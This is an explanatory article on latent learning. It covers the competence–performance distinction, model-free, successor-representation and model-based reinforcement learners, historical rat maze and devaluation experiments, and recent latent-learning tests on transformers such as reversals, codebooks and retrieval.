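# Latent learning, navigation and devaluation tests from animal psychology, applied to artificial agents

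## What it means to know something and not show it

Latent learning is learning that does not show in behaviour until a later task or motive makes it useful. A rat may wander through an empty maze for days without appearing to learn anything, then run to the far end with few errors soon after food first appears there. Psychologists have known of the effect since around 1930. They later devised related tests in which they block or shorten a familiar route, or make a reward worthless after an animal has learned to work for it. Researchers now give versions of these tests to language models and to reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

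### Competence and performance

These tests rely on the distinction between competence, which is what a subject knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion under the conditions at the time. The usual terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" or fail to follow a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their attention slipped or they ran out of working memory. Firestone calls such limits performance constraints.

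Developmental psychologists test for hidden knowledge by removing these constraints. Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry that they will fall. They may not know that unsupported things fall, or they may only have poor control of their hands. When experimenters had babies just watch objects, the babies stared longer at ones that floated with nothing underneath, as if surprised. The method can also provide evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

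A test score can overstate or understate what a subject knows. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who cheats and passes with one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. It adds that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against the first kind of error. Yet models also fail tests for reasons other than lack of knowledge. A base model, trained only to continue text, may be unable to answer in the format a test requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. Such a model may still show this competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions.

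Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to strings of words, and its performance in what it answers when prompted. The same paper cites Katzir for the opposing view that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. Latent learning tests can use a less demanding notion than either of these. *Just aware enough* (2026) takes one from Harding and Sharadin, on which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A rat in an empty maze has no reason to try to reach the end until the experimenter puts food there.

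A score on the training task cannot separate what an agent knows (its competence) from what it does (its performance). Two agents might both turn left at a junction every time and collect a reward every time, even though one has stored only that left is good here and the other has stored where both corridors lead and what lies at the end of each. Their scores would stay equal however many trials they ran, because on this task the extra knowledge never changes the right move. Low scores are ambiguous too, since a subject that knows an empty maze well but has no reason to go anywhere looks just like one that has never seen it.

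Researchers can ask people and language models to explain their reasoning. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) collected the rules that people and models gave for their answers to abstract puzzles, and classified those rules as well as counting correct answers. The classification required some interpretive judgement, and the human data included no rules for wrong answers. Rats can't explain their reasoning, so animal psychologists changed the task until the hidden knowledge affected the rats' behaviour.

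### The common plan of the tests

These tests begin either with an exposure phase, in which the subject encounters the environment before the tested goal or reward matters, or with ordinary training for a reward. The experimenter then changes one thing, such as putting food in a box that used to be empty, making the food no longer worth having, closing a corridor, or making it lead somewhere new. Finally, the experimenter must test the subject before it can learn the new answer by trial and error.

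The subject should find out about a change in its environment only at the spot where the change happens. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) placed simulated agents directly on the newly rewarded square, or next to a new barrier, and never let them walk there from the start. An agent that made the whole journey could learn the new value of its first turn by ordinary reinforcement, so a correct choice afterwards would prove little.

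The other precaution is to score only the first choice or to run the test without feedback, so that no reward arrives. With animals, a test without reward is called an extinction test. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a typical case. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a tray to get food. The experimenters either feed them their fill of that food or pair it with illness, then give back the lever, which no longer delivers food. If food did arrive, the rats could learn its new value during the test, and a drop in pressing would no longer be evidence of what they knew beforehand.

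Some studies use a looser measure, the speed of later learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) defines latent learning in a maze as faster learning of a later task by animals that have explored the maze than by naive ones. This measure requires an unexposed control, an otherwise identical subject that skips the exposure phase. It also requires some guard against other explanations, since a rat may learn faster merely because the apparatus no longer frightens it. In an experiment by Karn and Munn that Menezes and colleagues review, some rats got used to confinement but never explored the maze. The rats that had explored it did better, which counts against reduced fear as the explanation in that maze.

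### Three ways of storing what happened

Reinforcement learning theory has precise terms for what a subject might have stored, which Daw defines in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*. A state is a situation, such as a place in a maze or a lever in view. An action is something the subject can do there, such as turning left. A reward is a number for how good an outcome is. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. A transition function gives the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, so in a maze it describes the layout.

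Rewards often come several steps after the choice that led to them. A learner therefore needs the long-run worth of an action, which theorists write as Q(s,a):

Q(s,a) is the expected sum r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … after the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on.

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once a learner has Q for each action, it takes the action with the highest value. The learners differ in how they get Q.

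A **model-free learner** stores Q itself and nothing about what lies behind it. After each step it nudges the stored value towards what it has just found:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner got and what it expected. Here s′ is the state it has reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the update. Value spreads backwards through the maze over repeated journeys, first to the corridor next to the food and later to the junction before it. Daw and colleagues call this caching. The stored number is quick to look up, but it doesn't record whether the reward was food or water, or which box it came from.

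A **successor representation** divides the job in two. The learner keeps a table M(s,s′) of how often it expects to visit each future state s′ when starting from s, with later visits discounted by γ. In a separate list w(s′) it keeps the reward that each state brings. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)·w(s′),

summed over all states s′. To compare actions, the learner can keep one row of the table for each action in each state, so that Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′)·w(s′). It can build the table with the same kind of nudging that a model-free learner uses, except that it predicts visits where the other predicts reward. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the result as a compilation of the layout: the long-run totals survive, and the individual steps that produced them do not.

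A **model-based learner** keeps the individual steps. It stores the transition function T(s′|s,a) and the reward R(s′) of each state, and works out values only when it has to choose:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a)·[R(s′) + γ·max Q(s′,a′)].

The formula has Q on both sides, so the learner has to work through it step by step, from the present state to the next ones and then to those beyond. This takes almost no time or memory in a small maze but much more in a large one, and Daw and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate with each step of the search.

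### A worked example

A small maze can show where the three differ. From the start S, turning left leads through corridor L to box A, which holds a reward of 10. Turning right leads through corridor R to box B, which holds a reward of 1. The design follows an experiment by Momennejad and others that Carvalho and colleagues describe, in which people learned two sequences of pictures, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. Setting γ to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

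After ordinary training, all three learners go left. The model-free learner has Q(S,left) = 10 and Q(S,right) = 1. The successor learner has M(S,left,A) = 1 and M(S,right,B) = 1, with w(A) = 10 and w(B) = 1. The model-based learner has the steps S–L–A and S–R–B and the same two rewards.

**(a) Food appears after unrewarded exploration.** Suppose instead that both boxes were empty while the subject explored. The experimenter then puts it directly into A, where it finds food worth 10. The model-free learner had Q = 0 for both turns. By eating in A, it learns that A is good but not how to get there, so it has no preference at S. The successor learner's w(A) rises to 10, and since M(S,left,A) is already 1, left is now worth 10 and right 0. The model-based learner looks ahead from S and finds the food at the end of the left-hand route.

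**(b) The reward in A disappears.** After the ordinary training, the experimenter puts the subject into A several times with no reward there. The model-free learner never passes through S during these visits, so Q(S,left) stays at 10 and it still goes left, to an empty box. The successor learner sets w(A) to 0, calculates values of 0 for left and 1 for right, and goes right. The model-based learner also goes right. Cases (a) and (b) are both reward revaluation, in which the value of an outcome changes but the routes stay the same.

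**(c) The corridors swap.** L now leads to B, and R to A. The boxes keep their rewards, and the subject discovers the swap only by starting from L and from R. This is transition revaluation, which changes where states lead but not what the outcomes are worth. The model-free learner updates its values in the two corridors, but Q(S,left) is still 10. The successor learner updates its rows for L and R, but its row for turning left at S still predicts a visit to A. Both therefore go left and get 1. The model-based learner has updated the two transitions in its model, so when it looks ahead from S, it finds the 10 on the right.

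The result in (c) depends on whether the learner looks ahead from S. A successor learner that looked one step ahead and compared the values of L and R, both of which it has just revised, would go right. So would a model-free learner that stored values for places and looked one step ahead. The simulated agents of Russek and colleagues do look one step ahead, but the barrier in their maze is more than one step from the start. If an experimenter puts the change right next to the choice point, a subject with no map of the maze may still turn correctly.

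**(d) A bodily need changes.** Suppose A holds food and B holds water. After ordinary training, the subject eats its fill somewhere else and returns to S, never having visited A on a full stomach. Food is now worth nothing to it, so it should go right, but all three learners go left. The model-based learner knows exactly where both corridors lead and plans correctly, but its stored R(A) is still 10 because nothing has happened in A to revise it. To fix this, the learner must compute worth from its current need at the moment of choice.

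| Change | Best turn | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Food appears in A after unrewarded exploration | left | no preference | left | left |
| (b) A drops to 0; the subject learns this only in A | right | left | right | right |
| (c) L now leads to B and R to A; the subject learns this only from L and R | right | left | left | right |
| (d) A new need makes A worthless; the subject has not yet sampled A in that state | right | left | left | left |

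In case (d), the successor and model-based learners turn right if they compute the worth of each box from current need.

### What a pass can establish

Cases (a) and (b) distinguish a model-free learner from the other two, but only case (c) distinguishes the successor representation from a model-based learner. This matters for older evidence. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally taken success after either kind of revaluation as a sign of model-based learning. Success after reward revaluation isn't enough to show this, because a learner with only a table of expected visits could also succeed.

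Case (d) probes something else, namely whether a subject works out worth afresh or looks it up. It does not even require knowledge of the layout. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, describe a learner that stores a separate model-free value for each type of reward and adds them up according to present need:

V = m₁·V₁ + m₂·V₂ + …,

where each m stands for the strength of one need, such as hunger or thirst. In the small maze it would hold a food value of 10 for turning left and a water value of 1 for turning right. When hunger falls to 0, the left turn is worth 0 × 10 = 0, and the learner goes right at once. Yet it would fail case (b). If the food vanishes from A while the subject is still hungry, the stored food value for turning left stays at 10.

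Even a pass on (c) doesn't identify the mechanism, because a learner can update between the change and the test. Dyna-Q, which Russek and colleagues simulated, stores values but also replays remembered steps while nothing is happening. After the corridors swap, it replays "left from S leads to L" and pulls Q(S,left) down towards the new value of L, which is 1. Replaying the step from S to R pulls Q(S,right) up towards 10. By the time of the test, it can look up the right answer without planning. Dyna-Q passed every revaluation test they set when it had enough replay, but failed them all when it had too little. They also built a successor learner with replay, which still passed reward revaluation when it had too little replay. They suggest that experimenters could use this difference by shortening rest periods or filling them with a distracting task.

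The successor representation has another weakness that the four cases do not expose. Its table records where the subject expects to go under the policy it has been following, so places it has stopped visiting drop out. Suppose that R has a side door to a box C, which was empty throughout training, and that the subject has stopped using the door. The experimenter now puts the subject in C with a reward of 20. Only a reward has changed, but M(S,right,C) is close to 0, so the successor learner still values the right turn at about 1 and goes left for its 10. A model-based learner goes right and through the door. Russek and colleagues simulated a larger version of this problem and named it policy revaluation. One of their variants of the successor learner, which rebuilds the table from single steps before each choice, also failed, although it had handled unrewarded exploration and a blocked route.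 How a subject spent its exposure phase can therefore determine whether it passes later. Menezes and colleagues found that a successor agent learned a rewarded route faster when its earlier exploration had ended at the future reward site than when it had roamed the maze at random.

A pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Russek and colleagues ran their simulations over a wide range of settings. Learners incapable of passing a test failed it at every setting, but capable learners could also fail if their settings were bad. So if an animal or agent reliably passes more often than it would by guessing between two turns, and the test left no room for new learning, we can rule out every kind of learner that is incapable of passing. A failure is harder to interpret, because a rat that turns left in case (c) may have no map of the maze, or it may have a good one but have spent too little time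 in L and R to revise it.

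## Blodgett's and Tolman's unrewarded mazes

The first latent learning experiments were part of an argument about reward. Edward Thorndike's law of effect held that an animal needs a satisfying reward to strengthen a habit. Clark Hull's later principle of reinforcement required the reward to reduce a bodily need. Both definitions come from Ritchie's (1964) memoir *Edward Chace Tolman*, which reprints Tolman's autobiography. Tolman, a Berkeley psychologist, opposed both principles. He accepted that motives matter to learning, but he disliked the proposed mechanism. On Thorndike's account, he wrote, pleasantness was "shot at it, as from a squirt gun" once the animal had reached the goal. He could not see how a pleasure that was already over could act back on the brain and strengthen the right connections. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, found that rival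 theorists were still arguing heatedly over the question almost forty years after the law first appeared.

### Food on day 7 and food on day 11

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett, who coined the term "latent learning", published the first of the Berkeley experiments. He ran three groups of rats through a six-unit maze once a day. Each unit had a true path and a blind alley, and entering the alley counted as an error. Doors stopped the rats from going back the way they had come. The first group found food in the goal box at the end of every run. The second group found the box empty for the first six days and ate in the home cage about two hours after each run. From day 7 onwards, they found food in the box. The third group first found food there on day 3.

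Croake (1973) reports in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review of the latent learning literature, that the rats that first found food on day 7 were still entering as many blind alleys that day as on day 1. Almost as soon as they had eaten in the maze, they made as few errors as the rats that had eaten there all along. The group that first found food on day 3 improved just as abruptly.

Tolman and C. H. Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. All the rats were hungry and made one run a day. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it from day 11 onwards. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots their results over 22 days. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* records that on day 12 the late-fed group did as well as the group that had been fed in the maze every day.

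The timing of the improvement was evidence against the law of effect. A rat that first finds food at the end of its run on day 11 cannot use that discovery until day 12. By then the late-fed rats had received one reward in the maze, and the always-fed rats had received eleven. If rewards strengthen correct turns a little at a time, one reward should not have had the same effect as eleven. That reward also followed a run with many wrong turns, which it should have strengthened along with the right ones.

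A model-free learner would not improve that fast either, since one meal on day 11 would change only the value of the last step before the food.

The always-fed group was rewarded from the start, and its errors fell over many days. If a single meal could teach a rat the whole maze, these rats should have improved just as abruptly after their first meal.

Practice alone cannot explain the sudden improvement, because the never-fed rats had also made eleven runs by day 12 and did not suddenly improve. The results were also a problem for some of Thorndike's opponents. John Watson had rejected the law of effect and explained maze learning by how often and how recently an animal had made each movement. Edwin Guthrie thought that an animal simply repeats the last thing it did in a situation. Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, points out that a rat always leaves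 a section of the maze by the correct turn, because the doors let it out no other way. On Guthrie's theory, then, unfed rats should apparently have performed as well as fed ones, but they performed worse until the food arrived.

### Rats that wanted neither food nor water

In these experiments the rats were hungry while they explored, and the experimenters changed what was in the box. Another design keeps the maze the same and changes the rat's motivation. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa published a short abstract of such an experiment in 1940. Spence was a reinforcement theorist, but Tolman thought the experiment was probably the best demonstration of latent learning so far.

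The maze was a Y with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each day's trials. They ran anyway, because after every run the experimenters moved them to a cage with other rats. They made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. Then the experimenters made some of them hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test trial, both groups chose the arm that led to what they now needed more often than the other arm.

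Company in the cage was a kind of reward, but the rats got it after a run to either side, so it could explain why they ran at all but not why the hungry ones went left. However, Croake reports that when Spence and Lippitt switched the rats' needs the next day, the rats failed to switch sides. This weakens the result, because a rat that knew where both things were and chose by its current need should have switched.

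Later experiments with well-fed rats mostly showed latent learning. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale gave rats forty trials in a T-maze with an extra turn at the end of each arm, and the rats then made the correct choice significantly more often than chance. Donald Thistlethwaite put wet mash at one end of a Y-maze and gave full rats two free runs a day for six days. After 22 hours without food, they went to the mash. Howard Kendler found no effect, but he had only twelve rats. Irving Maltzman also found no effect. In his maze, each rat's cagemate was behind the food or water, and Croake suspects the rats were paying attention to the cagemate.

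Results were much worse when the rats were thirsty during training and hungry during testing. These rats had passed food every day on the way to water, which they wanted more. R. Christie found that rats trained hungry could find the water when they became thirsty, but rats trained thirsty could not find the food when they became hungry. In a further experiment, he let the rats explore an elevated runway and table beforehand, and both groups succeeded.

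E. L. Walker's experiment suggests why so many of these tests failed. He trained thirsty rats for ten days in a diamond-shaped maze with water on one side and food on the other, until 95% of them chose the water. In a similar experiment, Spence and Lippitt had made thirsty rats hungry instead at about this point, and the rats had kept going to the water side. Walker instead removed the water and ran the rats, still thirsty, for seven more days, until they chose each side half the time. When he then made them hungry, they chose the food side significantly more often. So the rats probably knew where the food was all along, but a strong habit of going for water had kept them from showing it.

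### Rewards that the experimenters may have missed

Hull's supporters replied that a rat could be rewarded even when the goal box was empty. At the end of each run, the experimenter lifted the rat out of the maze and returned it to its home cage, and in Blodgett's experiment this always happened at the goal box. Being removed would be a reward if the rat disliked the maze or had learned that it would be fed later in the home cage. A long open route might also be rewarding if it satisfied the rat's curiosity better than a dead end did.

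In 1951 MacCorquodale and Meehl tested a version of this idea. They built a copy of Blodgett's maze, put no food or water in it, and let rats explore it after 28 hours without food. After two days the rats were already avoiding the blind alleys and heading for the goal box. The experimenters concluded that getting out of a dead end is a small reward in itself.

They also had an explanation for the sudden drop in errors. In Hull's theory, the tendency to make a response is roughly its habit strength multiplied by the animal's drive:

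tendency = habit strength × drive.

Suppose that after unrewarded runs, the habit of taking the correct turn has a strength of 6 and the habit of entering the blind alley has a strength of 5 (the numbers are invented). Multiplied by a drive of 1, the two tendencies differ by only 1, and the rat often goes wrong. Once it finds food, the sights and smells of the maze begin to arouse an extra drive for food. If this raises the drive to 5, the difference becomes 5, and the rat rarely goes wrong, although neither habit has changed. Hull himself added a factor for the pull of an expected reward, partly to account for these experiments.

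This explanation concedes that the rat learned something before there was any food and showed it only afterwards. Researchers still disputed whether the rat could have learned without any reward at all. The explanation works only if the correct turn already had an advantage before food arrived, and a drop in errors before then is evidence that it did. Croake's account of Blodgett's experiment includes no such drop, but the unrewarded rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze did improve somewhat before they found food. B. Reynolds also saw improvement when he repeated Blodgett's experiment, and Jensen notes that rats can learn to avoid blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes.

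The best reply was to let the rats wander instead of running them from start to goal. C. E. Buxton put rats into a twelve-unit maze over three nights, varying where he put them in and took them out so that no one place was linked with going home. He then gave each rat a few bites of food in the goal box, where it had never eaten before, and moved it to the start. The rats that had explored the maze did better than those that had not.

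J. P. Seward's 1949 experiment is a still cleaner test. His rats explored a T-maze with two different end boxes for half an hour a day for three days. On the fourth day they had three more minutes in the maze and about 25 minutes in a waiting box. Seward then put each rat directly into one of the end boxes, where it found food, and moved it to the start. Most of the rats chose the side that led to the box where they had eaten. Control rats that had eaten in the same box without having explored the maze chose at chance. The rats had not walked to the food before the test, so the food could not have strengthened the turn that led to it. Rats also chose at chance when Seward removed either the cues inside the maze or those outside it.

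Curiosity cannot easily account for this. It might make a rat prefer open routes to dead ends, but it would not explain why the rat prefers the left box to the right one, let alone whichever box the experimenter later puts food in. Thistlethwaite made a related point against MacCorquodale and Meehl, arguing that when rats explore freely, nothing in particular rewards the turn that will later be correct. To explain the result by stored value, one would have to add that the rat, back at the start, somehow connects a turn with the box it leads to. Tolman said the rat had learned that connection.

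Free exploration also makes a proper unexposed control possible. On day 12 of Tolman and Honzik's experiment, the late-fed rats knew more about the layout than a rat that had just had its first meal in a new maze, but they were also used to the apparatus and to being handled. Jensen thinks no control group can fully correct for this in Blodgett's design. G. W. Haney's 1931 experiment had a better control. His rats explored a maze for 72 hours over four nights, while control rats spent the same nights in a rectangular alley with no blind alleys. When both groups then ran the maze for food, the explorers began with half as many errors as the controls.

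Jensen's own experiments pose a problem for Tolman's account. In the first, rats explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours over two days, while control rats stayed in a smaller one. On the second day of testing, the explorers covered a median of about 9 stretches of alley to reach the food, and the controls about 11.5 (the shortest route was 8). Jensen then removed the barriers, so that the maze had no dead ends and many possible routes. Six hours of exploration gave no advantage in this maze. On the first day the explorers covered about five more stretches than the controls, though the difference was not significant.

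His explanation was that rats grow tired of the cues in blind alleys and learn to avoid them, which later looks like knowledge of the maze. He rejected the objection that an open maze is too hard to learn, since with food present the rats improved within ten minutes of running. His argument is a fair challenge to the experiments that scored only blind alleys. But he had only fifteen rats in each group, and a rat with a good map might still take a roundabout way through a maze with many routes. His explanation also doesn't cover Seward's rats, which had two end boxes to choose between and no reason to be more tired of one than the other.

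### Failures to replicate

Reynolds did not replicate Blodgett's result, and neither did Meehl and MacCorquodale. Croake attributes this to their use of dry food, whereas Blodgett had given wet mash to rats that were both hungry and thirsty. Reynolds's rats had also run other mazes before. These explanations are plausible, but Croake offered them only after the results were in, and he had published a successful experiment of his own.

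Thistlethwaite's 1951 review, which has 76 references, sorted the experiments into four designs. Kendler and Maltzman both published replies. Croake used the same four designs in 1973, and his lists of positive and negative results add up as follows.

| Design | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded runs through the maze, then food (Blodgett) | 6 | 2 |
| Free exploration of the maze, then food (Haney, Buxton, Seward) | 9 | 2 |
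| Full rats pass food or water, then become hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Hungry or thirsty rats pass something they do not need, then their need changes | 6 | 11 |

These totals are rough. Croake lists MacCorquodale and Meehl's empty-maze experiment under full rats, though their rats were hungry. He also counts an experiment by H. W. Karn and J. M. Porter as positive, although he says its results were not statistically significant. Still, most failures are in the last row, where a strong competing need gave the rats a reason to ignore the food or to keep going to the water.

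Thistlethwaite concluded that latent learning is easiest to find when the maze is complex, the animal badly wants the reward, and the response that reveals the learning has not already brought the animal a relevant reward. The last condition fits Walker's rats well.

### Why some exploration helps more

The way an animal explores also affects how much it benefits from exploring. In the experiment by Karn and Munn that Menezes and colleagues review, some rats explored the maze until they reached the future food site, while others explored for the same length of time and were taken out wherever they were. Exploring until they reached the food site helped more. The design closely resembles Karn and Porter's. If it is the same experiment, the evidence is weaker than Menezes and colleagues suggest, because Thistlethwaite, like Croake, noted that the advantage of exploring over other preparation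 was not statistically significant.

The other animal evidence comes from a water maze, in which rats swim to a platform hidden under the surface. R. J. Sutherland and Linggard gave some rats experience of the platform in its future position, others experience of it in a wrong position, and the rest only a swim in a different pool. The rats that knew the right position learned fastest. Those that knew a wrong position were at first slower than the rats that had swum only in the different pool, but soon overtook them. However, a platform is a refuge for a swimming rat, so this exposure was not free of reward.

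To find out why the end point might matter, Menezes and colleagues simulated agents with a deep successor representation, in which a neural network replaces the table of expected visits. The agents explored a ten-by-ten grid or a copy of Tolman's fourteen-unit maze for 50 trials without reward, then for 50 with a reward at the goal. The unrewarded trials either ended at the future goal or started from several places and ran until time ran out. In the grid, a further group's unrewarded trials ended at a wrong location. Agents whose trials had ended at the future goal did best at first, but all the groups that had explored generally beat an agent that had not. When the agents received the grid as images, those whose trials had ended at the wrong location did worst of all in the earliest rewarded trials, as the rats had.

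To see what the agents had learned just before the reward appeared, the researchers used each agent's expected visits to calculate what every move would be worth if the goal gave a reward of 1 and everywhere else gave 0. In agents whose exploration had stopped at the goal, moves far away from it already had noticeable value. Their expected visits had also come to resemble those of an agent trained with reward, especially near the goal. In agents that had roamed, the value faded much closer to the goal. The agents that stopped at the goal had therefore learned part of a route to the food before there was any food, because their journeys used to end there.

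The same growing expectation of reaching the goal may also explain why errors can fall before any reward arrives. The simulated agents improved slightly during unrewarded trials, which the researchers attribute to this expectation. The network's estimates of reward were close to zero but not exactly zero, which was enough to affect some choices.

Part of the advantage was built into the simulation. To imitate the time a rat spends shut in the goal box, the researchers had the agents replay staying at the goal in every condition except roaming, so the two kinds of exploration differed in more than where they stopped. Without this replay, the agents did not learn the task at all. The researchers also tested a neural-network version of Dyna-Q, which gained about equally from every kind of exploration.

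Doors also change the result. D. T. Daub found in 1933 that rats that had explored a maze beat naive rats when there were no doors, but naive rats did just as well when one-way doors kept them moving forward. The simulated agents that explored with doors could later solve the maze without them, within a step limit that was too short for agents trained without doors throughout. Blodgett and Tolman both used doors, so the doors helped their rats a good deal in finding the way, whether or not there was food at the end.

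Less is known about the brain's role in latent learning. Zhang (2025), in *A novel behavioral paradigm in mice for studying learning of environmental structures*, attributes this partly to the limits of existing rodent tasks. Catherine Myers and colleagues reported in 2000 that people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, had trouble with a latent learning task. Such damage often extends beyond the hippocampus, so the result does not show that the hippocampus itself is responsible. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) describes a model of how the hippocampus might support latent learning. A simulated agent finds a wall while exploring and stores its location, although doing so brings no benefit yet. When the agent later finds a reward, it can work out a way round the wall even from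 places it has never visited, whereas an agent that stored nothing has to find the wall again first.

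## Latent learning tests on neural networks

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks can learn facts before they have any use for them, as the rats did. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, concluded that current systems mostly cannot. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, reported that language models do show latent learning. The two groups ran very different tests, and much of their disagreement comes from defining latent learning differently.

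### Facts learned for one question and needed for another

Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, build on a failure that Lukas Berglund and others named the reversal curse. A language model trained on "X is Y's son" often cannot say afterwards that Y is X's parent, though it easily infers this when the sentence is in its input. The model can therefore draw the inference from in-context knowledge (what it reads in its current input) but often not from in-weights knowledge (what training has stored in its parameters).

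People often describe the reversal curse as learning "A is B" but failing at "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid question. For example, "every dog is an animal" does not imply that every animal is a dog. A fair test uses the inverse relation, such as "parent of" for "child of".

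Lampinen and colleagues sketch the general problem in symbols. Let x be what the model reads, such as a document, or the name of a maze and what an agent has seen in it so far. Let t be a task cue, such as a question or a goal, and f(x,t) the right response. Training consists of sequences of the form

[x, t, f(x,t)].

Now let t′ be a different task that also applies to x, but that the model has practised only on other inputs. Let x′ be another input with the same correct responses, such as an empty context. The claim is that training on x with t will not, in general, enable the model to produce f(x,t′) when it is later given t′ with x′ instead of x. This should hold even if the model could have predicted that t′ was a likely question.

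In their example, x is "Plato taught Aristotle", t is "Who did Plato teach?" and t′ is "Who taught Aristotle?" They predict the following results.

| Question | Sentence in the context | Empty context |
|---|---|---|
| "Who did Plato teach?" (trained) | correct | correct |
| "Who taught Aristotle?" (untrained) | correct | wrong |

Two of the easier conditions serve as component checks, which test separately for each piece of knowledge and skill the main test requires. If the model can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" with nothing else in its context, it has stored the fact. If it can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" with the sentence in its context, it can reverse the relation. A wrong answer in the last condition is then more informative than a rat's wrong turn usually is, because we can rule out that the model never learned the fact or doesn't understand the question.

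### Codebooks, reversals and mazes

The researchers trained fairly small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, from scratch so that they would know exactly what each model had seen. Their first test used 4,096 codebooks. Each had a name and mapped the same 40 input symbols to symbols from a set of 128. Some training documents contained a codebook's definition, some contained a message and its encoded version, and some contained both.

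For some codebooks, certain symbols never appeared in the encoding exercises. The model still saw these symbols and their translations in the codebooks' definitions. In the main test, it had to encode a message made up only of the omitted symbols, given the codebook's name but not its definition.

The model passed the component checks. It could recite the definition when given the name, encode the missing symbols with the definition in view, and encode new messages from memory if they used symbols it had practised. But it scored close to zero on the main test. It could recite a symbol's translation and still fail to write it down when encoding.

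The second test used invented facts. For instance, "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". The researchers trained the model on 20,000 such facts and the reversals of 19,800 of them, then tested it on the remaining 200 reversals. It again scored close to zero, although it could recall the 200 facts in their original direction.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes such failures more narrowly to the left-to-right order in which these models predict text, and reports that training on both orders largely removes the problem. This can't explain all of Lampinen and colleagues' results. In training, 99% of their model's facts appeared in both orders, yet the model still could not reverse the remaining 1%. The codebook definitions also give each input symbol before its translation, which is the same order used in encoding, so no reversal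 is needed.

Models can also appear to show latent learning when they are only using associations. In a third test, with 1,100 entities and 64 possible answers per question, an ordinary transformer did fairly well on reversals as long as similar things had similar properties. A model that has never read that eagles have wings can guess it from how often eagles appear with other birds. When the researchers chose wrong answers that shared these associations, the transformer's scores fell.

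Lampinen and colleagues suspect that associations also explain an earlier success by Berglund and others, who trained models on separate documents. Some documents said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and others said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to reply as Latent's AI, the models could answer in German. The words may have been associated strongly enough to prompt the German reply, and success rates in such studies are usually low. But Lampinen and colleagues accept that they have not found exactly where models' ability to generalise ends.

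The fourth test is the closest to the rat experiments. An agent moves through a maze of rooms that contains 20 objects, and it sees only the five-by-five squares around it. In training, 15 of the objects serve as goals. The agent often passes the other five but has to go to them only in the test. In one version, the agent learned by reinforcement from images in 3,072 mazes. In the other, it learned to imitate the best routes through 100 smaller mazes drawn in text characters. The researchers also trained the agents to reproduce or predict what they saw, so that they could not ignore the five objects.

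The agents could reach the trained goals from new starting points but did much worse with the other five objects. Their scores on those five were still above zero, because an agent can find an object just by searching. Testing the same agent in a maze it had never visited could show how much of the score came from searching.

### Supplying the right memory

The researchers then gave the models what they call oracle retrieval. For each question, during both training and testing, they picked at least one training episode that contained the necessary information and placed it in the model's context, usually among some irrelevant episodes. In the Plato example, this changes the fourth condition into the third.

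Retrieval largely solved the codebook and reversal tests. It also improved navigation to the five untrained objects, though scores stayed far below those for trained goals. It worked well only if training had included practice at using the context, for example on documents that gave a fact together with its reversal.

| Test | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval, but no practice with context |
|---|---|---|---|
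| Reversals | close to zero | high | about 12% |
| Codebooks | close to zero | high | about 6% |
| Maze (reinforcement learning) | low, partly from searching | better, but far below trained goals | fails |

Retrieval adds text to each training step, but the extra text alone does not explain the benefit, because training the ordinary model on much larger batches did not help. Retrieving irrelevant episodes did not help either, so the benefit depends on what the retrieved episodes contain.

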